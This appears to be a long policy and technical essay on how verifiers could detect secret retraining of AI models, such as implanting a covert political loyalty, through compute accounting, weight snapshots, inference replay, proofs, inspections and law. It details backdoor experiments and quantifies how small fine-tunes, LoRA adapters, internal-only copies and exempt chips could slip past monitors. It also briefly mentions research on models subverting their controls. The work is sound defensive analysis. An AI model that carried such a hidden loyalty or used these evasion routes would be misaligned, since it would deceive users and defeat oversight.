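| Change | Weights | Examples processed | Estimated time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable shift from harmful question answering | 7 billion | 500 | 35 seconds |
| Declaration triggered by one sentence | 7 billion | 896 | 1 minute |
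| Narrow secret loyalty | 7 billion | 81,000 | 1.6 hours |
| Narrow secret loyalty | 32 billion | 81,000 | 7.2 hours |

These figures leave out failed attempts and the work of writing the artificial conversations. A developer that needed 100 attempts to get the 32-billion-weight version right would use about 720 chip-hours, which is still very little. A frontier model might need more examples than these smaller ones, although the same training set worked about equally well on models that differed twentyfold in size.

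The loyalty was also less reliable outside the researchers' own test conversations. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the trigger condition, it brought out the behavior in only 40% to 50% of attempts. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable.

### A worked example with 70 billion weights

The following is arithmetic, not a measurement. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a dense model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens, updating all the weights:

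6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

4.2 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ per second) = 105,000 seconds, or about 29 chip-hours

This allowance is fairly generous. Under the table's assumptions, training the secret loyalty into a model of this size would take about 16 chip-hours.

A cluster of 100,000 chips supplies 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If declared work accounts for 99% of them, the other 720,000 could hold about 25,000 retraining runs of roughly 29 chip-hours each. Reducing the unexplained share to between 5% and 10% seems a plausible target for current methods, but that would leave room for 125,000 to 250,000 runs.

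To rule out even one run, the accounts would have to cover all but 0.00004% of the chips' time, or about one second per chip per month. Nothing in the literature on compute accounting comes close to that. Compute accounting therefore can't establish premise 5 for small fine-tuning runs, and its proponents don't claim it can. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude smaller-scale work so that verification doesn't intrude on it.

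Random snapshots of the weights work a little better because they don't depend on totals. At Shavit's rate of 0.1 per chip per day, 29 chip-hours would produce an average of 0.12 snapshots. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%, however many chips share the work. This assumes that every chip reports its hashes. If the verifier inspected only a random tenth of the chips, the chance would be about 1%.

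An 11% chance of detection would deter a covert adversary only if the loss from getting caught were about nine times the gain. But if a developer did 20 such runs, perhaps including failed attempts, the chance of at least one snapshot would rise to about 91%.

### What hourly snapshots would change

If each chip took a snapshot every hour on average, at least one snapshot would almost certainly capture a run of 29 chip-hours. The three-chip-hour fine-tune from the first section would have a 95% chance of being captured, but the snapshots would miss a one-minute run on a single chip about 98% of the time.

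The difficulty with snapshots is that they delay declared training, since one frozen chip holds up the rest. Taking a snapshot of each chip every hour would interrupt a run on 10,000 chips nearly three times a second. If each interruption lasted a second, at least one chip would be frozen about 94% of the time, and the run would barely progress.

The verifier could instead freeze all the chips at the same random moment, which would take one second an hour, or 0.03% of the time. The chance of detection would then depend on how long the secret run lasted. On 16 chips, the 70-billion-weight example takes 1.8 hours, which gives an 84% chance that a snapshot falls within it. For a 17-minute run, the chance would be 25%. The developer might also react to the shared signal before the firmware does, a concern Shavit raised.

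Storage would be expensive too. If a model with 70 billion weights is stored at two bytes per weight and split across eight chips, each chip's shard takes up 17.5 gigabytes. If 100,000 chips each saved their shard every hour, they would produce 1,260 petabytes a month. Cankaya and colleagues put the cost of storing that much data, in their case a year of network traffic, at about €22.5 million. The developer could avoid most of this storage if its training were exactly repeatable, because it could then recalculate a shard whenever the verifier asked for one.

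Hourly snapshots look much more practical on chips that only serve models. Eight chips serving a model together would lose about eight seconds an hour, or 0.2% of their time. The weights of a served model don't change, so the developer needs to store only one copy, and every hash should match one on a short list of approved hashes. A hash that isn't on the list would be suspicious even if the training had taken place elsewhere. The logging firmware would still need to be able to find an adapter in memory.

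### Changes ranked by what they leave behind

The table ranks ways of changing the 70-billion-weight model, starting with the one that leaves the most evidence. The token counts are assumptions. The reinforcement learning estimate uses the earlier figures of 5% efficiency for generating text and 40% for training on it.

| Change | Chip-hours | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining on 10 trillion tokens | 2.9 million | About 4,000 chips busy together for a month, and new weights |
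| Long reinforcement learning on 100 billion generated tokens | 107,000 | Weeks of activity, most of which looks like serving, and new weights |
| Short fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 29 | A few hours of training on a server or two, and new weights |
| LoRA on the same data | 19 | Slightly less activity, and a small adapter beside the original weights |
| Merging or editing weights | Close to zero | New weights |
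| Changed system prompt | None for training | Different text in the model's input |

On a cluster of 100,000 chips, even full retraining uses only about 4% of a month's chip-hours. It would exceed a 1% remainder but fit within a 5% remainder. With a 5% remainder, the verifier would have to find it by noticing thousands of chips working together, which is much easier than noticing one server. Six reinforcement learning runs of the size in the table would together fit within a 1% remainder.

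Short fine-tuning and LoRA runs use too little compute for compute accounting to detect. The classifiers described in the previous section have some chance of recognizing them, though disguised LoRA is the hardest to catch. LoRA doesn't change the hash of the original weights, so the verifier must also require a hash of any adapters.

Merging means combining the weights of two models, for instance by averaging them. This takes only a few operations per weight, so an ordinary processor could do it. Someone must have trained the second model, but the chip-hours that took may be in another company's accounts or predate the agreement. Some edits to weights need forward passes to work out what to change, but these look like ordinary use. For both merges and edits, the changed weights are the main evidence.

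Small changes to the weights can be visible in a model's output. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made 290 altered versions of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights by fine-tuning them, adding random noise to the weights, or setting some weights to zero. Their test could reliably detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand. However, they picked those weights at random or by size, and someone who edits a model for a purpose might change its ordinary output less.

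Changing a model's system prompt can change its behavior a great deal, but the change doesn't alter the weights or appear in training records. Chauvin and colleagues count three such incidents with Grok in 2025. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. To detect such a change, the verifier needs a record of the model's full input or a test of its output.

### Checking the model instead of the run

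Because small runs are hard to find, the verifier could check the model itself. The developer would commit to the approved weights, any adapters and the system prompt by giving the verifier a hash of each. As with the network taps, the verifier would then recompute a random sample of recorded answers in a trusted cluster, using the approved weights. The developer could still fine-tune the model secretly, but it would risk detection whenever it used the result to answer a user.

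The main technical obstacle is that honest answers vary. A model calculates a score for every possible next token, and the software then picks one partly at random. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of this variation by having the developer and the verifier use the same random seed. The software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The verifier feeds the recorded answer through the approved model, adds the same random numbers, and calculates for each token

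gap = (s_v + T × r_v) − (s_c + T × r_c)

where

- s is the score the approved model gives a token
- r is the random number that the seed produces for it
- T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness there is
- v is the token the verifier would have picked
- c is the token the developer claims the model picked.

If both picked the same token, the gap is zero. This happened for more than 98% of tokens when the developer's setup was honest, and rounding caused the mismatches in the rest. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds what honest setups produce. Karvonen and colleagues also tested fingerprints like those Cankaya suggests, which are compressed records of the model's intermediate numbers.

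Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process its tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues cite a three- to fivefold speedup. At that rate, rechecking 1% of all answers would take about 0.2% to 0.3% of the compute used to generate them.

### Error rates

Most of these studies report AUC, the chance that a test gives a randomly chosen altered case a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Karvonen and colleagues calculated AUC for false-alarm rates of up to 1%. Many of the tests use quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money.

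| Check | Needs the approved weights | Change tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with the same seed | Yes | 4-bit quantization | AUC above 0.999 with 300 tokens |
| Fingerprints of intermediate numbers | Yes | 4-bit quantization | AUC above 0.999 with 2 tokens |
| Rank test | Yes | Hidden prompt that removes safeguards | 86–90% detected on average, at a 5% false-alarm threshold |
| Rank test | Yes | 8-bit quantization | 5–13% detected on average, at the same threshold |
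| Log-probability tracking | No | Fine-tuning, noise and removed weights | AUC of 0.915 |

The rank test comes from Zhu and colleagues. It compares each answer with 100 answers that the approved model gives to the same prompt, to detect a pattern of unusually likely or unlikely answers. It works without the seed. The percentages are averages over cases in which the altered model answered different shares of the requests, from none to all. At a 5% false-alarm threshold, a result of 5% means the test was no better than chance. When the researchers moved an unchanged model to a different type of chip, the test raised an alarm 6% to 9% of the time.

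The replay results are impressive, but the main tests in *DiFR* didn't include a fine-tuned substitute. A small fine-tune could be easier or harder to detect than 4-bit quantization, depending on how much it changes the model's ordinary answers.

Lamerton and Roger used KL divergence to measure how far each loyal model's next-token probabilities were from the original model's. On ordinary conversations the divergence was very small, at 0.0040 for the model with 32 billion weights. They had trained the loyal models to stay close to the originals on such text, but a difference remained.

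When two models are this similar, an ideal statistical test with 1% false alarms and 1% misses needs roughly 10.8 tokens divided by the KL divergence per token. For the 32-billion-weight model, that is about 2,700 tokens, or a few pages of text. Without a shared seed, a real verifier would need more, because it wouldn't know what the altered model looked like. With a shared seed, it might need fewer than 2,700, because random sampling would cause much less of the difference between the outputs.

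If this estimate is roughly right, the verifier could detect the loyalty in ordinary answers without triggering it. By contrast, Lamerton and Roger tried five methods of questioning the loyal models, and none of the methods revealed the loyalty to an auditor who didn't know which politician the model favored. When the auditor knew the name, the best result was 17%. Comparing the model with its approved weights therefore looks much more promising than trying to provoke the loyalty.

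### Rare substitutions and innocent differences

A developer might send only some requests to a retrained model. Averaging over thousands of tokens then works less well, because most of the tokens come from the approved weights. Karvonen and colleagues note that their token check tests a batch as a whole, while fingerprints can test a single answer. The verifier must still sample at least one answer from the retrained model.

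Fingerprints show only that an answer is consistent with the approved model's calculations, not that the model wrote it, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend combining fingerprints with the seed check.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for cases where only a fraction of requests goes to another model, and it doesn't need a seed. The test first adjusts for differences that affect the whole batch, such as a slightly different temperature, then counts the answers that remain unusually unlikely. The paper reports that this detects low rates of substitution with few queries and keeps false alarms under control across a range of honest providers. But the test is meant to catch substitution by cheaper models, which probably differ from the original more than a lightly fine-tuned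 copy does.

Honest providers also use different default system prompts, so the test has to tolerate those differences. This is a disadvantage for a verifier worried about hidden prompts, who would do better to have the developer commit to one prompt and to treat any other as a violation.

Some mismatches have innocent causes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) mentions that a busy provider may send requests to a less loaded version of a model, which may have been fine-tuned differently. Software bugs can also cause mismatches. Karvonen and colleagues describe one at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks.

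Rinberg and colleagues tested their method on models with 3 to 30 billion weights, but their paper gives two different false-alarm rates for the same result. The abstract gives less than 10⁻², or 1%, while the introduction gives 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times lower. In 10,000 checks of honest output, that is the difference between about 100 false alarms and one.

### Checks from outside

Every method that compares output with approved weights requires a copy of those weights, which ordinary users of a proprietary model don't have. Chauvin and colleagues offer a partial substitute that compares a model's current output with its earlier output.

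One way to detect a small change to a model is to send it a single letter, "x", and ask for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the monitor repeats the request, averages the results, and tests whether the averages have changed since an earlier date. This method could detect a single fine-tuning update on one example, although LoRA fine-tuning was difficult for every method tested to detect. Hourly monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per model at the prices used in the estimate.

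Researchers monitored 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found many likely changes. At one provider, Fireworks, they found nine across 14 services, or about two per service per year. The method can't distinguish retraining from an update to the software or chips. It also works only where the provider reveals probabilities, as was the case for 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models. Verifiers could still use it as a cheap way to notice that something has changed and ask for an explanation.

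### Proofs for a model of this size

A cryptographic proof would let the verifier check an answer without holding the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes one produced for Llama-2-70B, which has as many weights as the model in the worked example. Lim and Yong divide the calculation into 163 pieces and commit to the numbers passing between them. They then prove the two pieces that handle the input and the output, and three chosen at random from the other 161. This took 21 minutes on a computer with two terabytes of memory, and checking the proof took 46 seconds.

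If retraining had changed every layer of the model, any of the three random pieces should expose it. One check would have only a 3 in 161 chance (about 1.9%) of catching an edit confined to one piece. But a model with edited weights uses them for every answer, so repeated checks would eventually find the edit. Lim and Yong calculate that 160 checks give a 95% chance of catching it. At 21 minutes each, they would take about 56 hours of computing.

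There are several reasons not to rely on this yet. The proof covers a version of the model that uses whole numbers, and in tests such a version chose the same next token as the ordinary one at only about 85% of positions. The proof doesn't show that the developer used that version to answer the user. The prototype also doesn't guarantee that the proof reveals nothing about the weights. And the verifier has to choose the random pieces after the developer has committed to its numbers. Otherwise, the developer could keep trying until the choice suited it.

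### What these checks miss

Lim and Yong write that a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name." It fixes those weights as they are on the day the developer makes it. If the developer had already given the model a secret loyalty, every later check would still pass. The verifier therefore also needs evidence of how the approved weights were produced, which depends on premise 3 and the checks on declared runs.

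Examining the training data may help. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how concerning 100 conversations from each training set were. When loyal conversations made up 12.5% of the set, seven conversations received the highest rating, and five of those were loyal. When they made up about 3%, three received the highest rating and one was loyal, but a single correct flag could be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated data could escape this monitoring, since other researchers have passed traits to a model through text that looks harmless.

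The developer will also want to approve new versions. Each version needs a new commitment, and the verifier has to check the training that produced it from the previous one. The verifier may be able to repeat that training in full, as with any short declared fine-tune.

The most serious gap is a retrained copy that is used only inside the company. A developer could leave the public model unchanged and use the copy for its own research or to advise its executives, so a sample of public answers would contain nothing from it. To find the copy, the verifier would also have to record employees' prompts and the answers they receive, or take frequent snapshots on every chip that could hold the model. The developer would have to declare every model it runs internally, including experimental ones that change daily, and few of those would have approved weights to compare them with.

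## What access governments have to data centers

To find a retrained copy that a company uses only internally, a verifier needs evidence from the company's own data centers. A government's access to that evidence depends on what the law requires and what the company volunteers.

### Three classes of access

Wasil and colleagues group verification methods by whose cooperation they need. National technical means, a term from arms control, need no permission from the state under suspicion. Access-dependent methods need that state's permission, for instance to let inspectors into a building. Hardware-dependent methods need rules for how chipmakers design chips. The table sorts the methods from earlier sections into these classes, including some that Wasil and colleagues don't cover.

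| Method | Access needed | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, customs and sales records | None from the developer | National technical means |
| Whistleblowers | None, if insiders can reach the verifier | National technical means |
| Electricity use of a whole site | Grid data, or a meter outside the site | National technical means |
| Tracking changes in a model's output | An ordinary customer account | Closest to national technical means |
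| Adding up cloud customers' use | Operator's billing records | Access-dependent |
| Repeating declared runs or recorded answers | Operator's records and a trusted cluster | Access-dependent |
| Server power meters, current probes, network taps | Installed devices, and entry to inspect them | Access-dependent |
| Checks of serial numbers and tampering | Entry for inspectors | Access-dependent |
| Telemetry from a distrusted operator | Chipmaker firmware that signs the readings | Hardware-dependent |
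| Weight snapshots and workload certificates | Chipmaker firmware, and entry for random inspections | Hardware-dependent |

The methods that need no access can reveal a large data center, but only two of them, whistleblowing and output tracking, could reveal a small retraining run.

A right to enter data centers wouldn't be enough to detect undisclosed training either. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, examine training records, look for tampering and read activity logs. They say inspections will probably reveal unauthorized training only if the chips keep such logs. No chip on sale appears to keep them in the form the proposals require. Wasil and colleagues also describe challenge inspections, which a verifier can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons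 does. But a fine-tune on two servers can finish in under two hours, so without logs, an inspector who arrived the same afternoon would probably find no evidence of it.

### What the law allows

The main AI laws and orders require developers to produce documents, but contain few provisions on buildings or chips. The table summarizes three of them as adopted.

| Law | Enter a data center | Read chip logs | Demand compute records | Report a small retraining run |
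|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Not in the order | No | Companies had to report the location and capacity of very large clusters | Not specifically |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | No explicit power | Only by asking the developer for them | Yes | No, but the developer must keep its documentation up to date |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | Only if the developer deploys a substantially modified model |

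The US order required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to tell the government about current and planned training, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. That threshold was about 2.4 million times the 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP used in the previous section's fine-tune of 29 chip-hours. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning the order into a rule with quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

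The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 705 of that act lets the president demand records and inspect premises when necessary to enforce the act. The government might therefore have been able to claim a right to enter data centers, but the order required only reports.

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand a developer's technical documentation, which must include the compute and time used for training, and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself through an interface or the source code. It can appoint independent experts to do this. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

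These powers apply to any developer that sells a model in the EU, even if it trained the model elsewhere. They don't expressly include entering a data center. Article 75 gives the Commission's AI Office the powers of a product regulator over an AI system whose maker also developed the underlying model. Under EU product law, those powers include entering business premises, which could help the office inspect a data center in the EU but not one outside it.

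The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat everything a developer does to its own model after the large pre-training run as development of the same model, so a small fine-tune doesn't create a new model or require a separate notification. The one-third threshold from the first section applies only to companies that modify someone else's model. The developer has to describe the fine-tune in its documentation, but the Commission sees that documentation only if it asks. The Commission could also ask a developer to list all its fine-tunes, but it would have no independent record to check the answer against.

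California's law, signed in September 2025, also starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. It's unclear whether a fine-tune of 29 chip-hours would count as substantial. Large developers must also write regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally and send them to the state. Few other legal duties cover internal use.

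SB 53 may be more useful for making developers' safety promises enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer's framework promised to review every retraining of a deployed model, a secret retraining would break the law. Someone would still have to discover the retraining, which SB 53 makes somewhat more likely by protecting employees who report certain dangers.

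New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Like California's law, it deals mainly with documents and incidents.

Governments also have ordinary powers, such as subpoenas and search warrants. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court could order the company to hand over training records if they are relevant to the case. But governments generally use these powers after something has gone wrong, and a secret loyalty is designed not to cause a visible incident.

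### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary measures. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that in June Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Such a review could establish what a model was like when tested, but the developer could retrain it the next day.

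On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. According to Crowell & Moring, the companies committed to monitor models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and submit to outside audits. The named risks include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An audit designed around these risks could easily miss a model's secret political loyalty.

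The accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. It is due to report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Nothing published by early October gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Its head, Jay Clayton, has said it will consider what Congress could do, but Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

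### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for a time, have closer access to training than any government official. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised them access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge.

Anthropic began by giving access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's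 approval to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as an example of what the company can't publish for commercial reasons, and presents evaluators' access as the alternative. This suggests that METR may be able to see such records, which is encouraging for compute accounting. But evaluators can't see the model's architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. Without the architecture, they can't independently calculate how much compute a declared run should have taken, or repeat the run.

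OpenAI announced its program on 16 November. In a passage quoted by ITPro, the company promises assessors access to checkpoints, source code and training data, "based on what each evaluation needs". These are most of the components of a training transcript. METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will examine models during training.

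The other two projects focus on how models behave and how well OpenAI tests them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

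Apollo Research's earlier post, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that testing only the final version of a model can't reveal problems that arise earlier in development. It points to models that a company uses internally long before release. The same reasoning applies to secret retraining, but none of the announced assessments is meant to establish whether OpenAI has disclosed all its training runs. Apollo will see selected models, according to ITPro, and a developer is unlikely to select a model it is keeping secret.

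Critics say OpenAI's program falls short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must inform the company before any substantive conversation. This matters for detecting a secret training run because an employee who had noticed one would want to talk without the company knowing. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the arrangements to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable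 but agrees that the access isn't what Altman promised.

The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially, which removes one conflict of interest. But an evaluator that hopes to be invited back still has a reason to be cautious about criticizing the company. Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the limits it worked under, so readers can at least judge how much to trust a favorable report.

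An evaluator with employee-level access could do more to detect undisclosed runs without any new technology. It could read the records of the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, and ask the company to explain a random sample of jobs, or pick jobs itself and interview the people who started them. The company controls those records, so these checks wouldn't satisfy premise 2. But to hide a run, someone would then have to falsify records that many engineers use every day, which is riskier than not mentioning the run.

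### Checking a rival state

The United States and China agreed in September to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. Before the leaders' next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, the same article reported.

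After the summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. His account, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention inspections. China's official summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The warning channel relies on each government to report its own incidents. The dialogue has therefore produced no known means of verification.

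Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. If the two countries agreed to inspections, inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, whereas secure remote reporting would take years to develop. Fewer governments would have to agree if fewer countries held large numbers of AI chips.

Baker and colleagues propose combining six sources of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one of them, fully implemented, should verify compliance, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The last three depend on people and need relatively little preparation. The technical ones can probably be evaded until researchers solve a long list of problems.

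Human sources are less useful for detecting small runs. Baker and colleagues note that the value of a whistleblower program depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Training a frontier model takes many people, but two or three trusted engineers could fine-tune one. If each person involved had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 95% with 300 people and about 3% with three.

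Cankaya also warns that a state can build a replica of the monitoring equipment and practice attacks on it in secret. In the proposed system, the attacker would still have to keep the monitors producing plausible hashes while it cheated, because the verifier would notice if the hashes stopped. An attack that worked on one component in a laboratory might therefore fail against the whole system.

Military data centers are a more basic problem because a state could accept every inspection of its commercial clusters and still retrain the same model on exempt military chips. In a draft, Cankaya asks what scale of evasion would matter but doesn't answer. A small exemption might be tolerable in an agreement to slow the development of more capable models, but even one exempt server is enough to retrain a particular model that a state has promised never to retrain.

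States would also need a reason to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest verifying how chips are used could replace broad export bans, so a country might accept monitoring in exchange for better chips. That offer may now appeal less to China. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200s it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build up its own chip industry.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

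Proposals for AI inspections borrow heavily from nuclear arms control. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year to confirm, for example, the number of warheads on a missile. Wasil and colleagues see these inspections as a model for data centers because they were limited in number and followed a fixed procedure for counting specific hardware. Eighteen visits a year might be enough for a small cluster. In Shavit's example, inspectors trying to catch a run of GPT-3's size would need to examine about 14 chips per visit if the run used 1,000 chips, and 1,350 if it used 100,000.

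The two fields also share an advantage: a violation depends on a scarce physical input with a narrow supply chain. Inspectors can count and seal chips, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts uniquely numbered seals on nuclear material.

Compute accounting has a close nuclear counterpart. The IAEA compares the material a plant should hold with the material it measures, and calls the difference "material unaccounted for". It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a reprocessing plant separated 8,000 kilograms a year and measured it with a 1% error, 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs, could go missing unnoticed. Nuclear accounts are therefore too imprecise on their own. Compute accounts are worse by a factor of thousands, because if 1% of the computing done by 100,000 chips is unaccounted for, that leaves room for about 25,000 small retraining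 runs a month.

The IAEA makes up for the error by monitoring the plant's exits with cameras and radiation detectors, which plutonium must physically pass to leave. A developer can copy a LoRA adapter without moving any physical object, and the adapter may not need to leave the data center at all. Nuclear work also tends to leave particles that inspectors can find on surfaces years later, whereas a chip's memory keeps no trace of a training run once the operator has overwritten it. The evidence then exists only if someone was recording during the run.

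The comparison with the IAEA also fails because of which countries get inspected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in countries that have given up nuclear weapons. The five recognized nuclear powers don't have to open their weapons programs to the IAEA. They include the United States and China, the two countries an AI treaty would most need to cover.

New START is a better precedent because the two strongest powers inspected each other. But the inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A state that relied on access to a rival's data centers for its security could likewise lose that access just when relations were at their worst. It could keep the hashes it had already collected, but it could no longer check them.

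### When the government itself is under suspicion

So far, the verifier has been a government, or someone a government might trust. But a model could be secretly loyal to a state. Suppose a government runs a model for its tax office, courts or police and promises that the model doesn't favor the ruling party. If the same government employs the inspectors, it is both prover and verifier. Better chips or more accurate meters won't help, because the inspectors can report that everything is in order whatever the meters show.

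The US task force illustrates the conflict. According to El Cronista, the Director of National Intelligence heads it, its members include a senior Defense Department official, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. It therefore could not credibly assure the public about a model used by the Defense Department or the White House.

A court or parliament might do better. A parliament could appoint an auditor whom ministers can't dismiss, give the auditor's staff security clearance, and let opposition parties choose some of those staff. The auditor would hold the hashes of the approved weights and have the right to choose which recorded answers to recompute. This would work only while the parliament and the courts remained independent, and a government that feared losing power might have an incentive to weaken both.

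A rival state would be harder to intimidate, and could hold a copy of the hashes under a treaty. But it may care only about capabilities that threaten it. Two governments could agree on strict checks for cyberweapons while each ignored the answers the other's model gave to that country's citizens. If a rival announced finding a secret loyalty in the model, many citizens would suspect propaganda.

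Independent evaluators would be more credible, but the government would decide whether to let them in. Ordinary users can track a public model's output without permission, so they could notice a change. They couldn't do this for a model that only officials can use.

Insiders are the remaining source of information, but Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state might stop employees from contacting the verifier. They suggest regular in-person interviews, so that talking to an inspector isn't suspicious in itself. The interviewers would need to come from outside the government, and an employee with classified knowledge might still face prosecution for speaking to them.

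Perhaps the most workable arrangement would divide the task among several bodies with different interests. A court, an opposition party and a group of allied states might each control a system in a trusted cluster like Cankaya's, alongside the government's own system. But Cankaya's rule that all the systems must agree would let the government block unfavorable findings, so each body would need the right to disclose publicly that it disagreed.

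No such body exists, and none of the technical proposals settles who would appoint it. In a country where the government controls the courts, the press and the data centers, compute records would offer citizens almost no protection.

### How verification could be abused

The companies' most immediate worry is theft. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. If the verifier is a foreign government, it might also steal the model weights. The main technical safeguards are to give the verifier only hashes and to keep confidential data inside the monitored building. Cankaya adds that a hostile government could recruit the guards or inspectors, and proposes letting the prover insist on teams from different backgrounds who watch one another.

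Customers worry that a domestic government might order the developer to hand over their questions and the model's replies, which the developer would be keeping for months for later checks. Hashing doesn't protect against this. The developer could protect customers by deleting the records after a few weeks, but that would leave the verifier less time to ask for them.

The danger to customers also depends on what the verifier checks for. Enforcing a ban on uses such as fraud requires examining what people ask the model to do. The program in the trusted cluster can check a promise not to retrain just by confirming that the recorded answer came from the approved weights. Limiting the program to that test would remove most of the reason for reading users' conversations, but a government could later press for more tests.

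Verification could also concentrate power. A body that knows what every large cluster is doing has valuable information, and if it can disable chips, it can shut down a competitor or a critic. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. They would also exclude small-scale work, which protects researchers and small companies.

This last safeguard conflicts with the aim of catching small runs. A system that could detect any fine-tune of 29 chip-hours anywhere would have to monitor individual servers in universities, hospitals and small companies. I think that would be worse than leaving some retraining undetected, at least for promises about a model's conduct rather than its most dangerous capabilities.

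A narrower system could cover only the developers that have made such a promise and the chips that hold the models concerned, so the owners of other chips would have nothing to report. The system would work only if the models' weights never left the monitored area.
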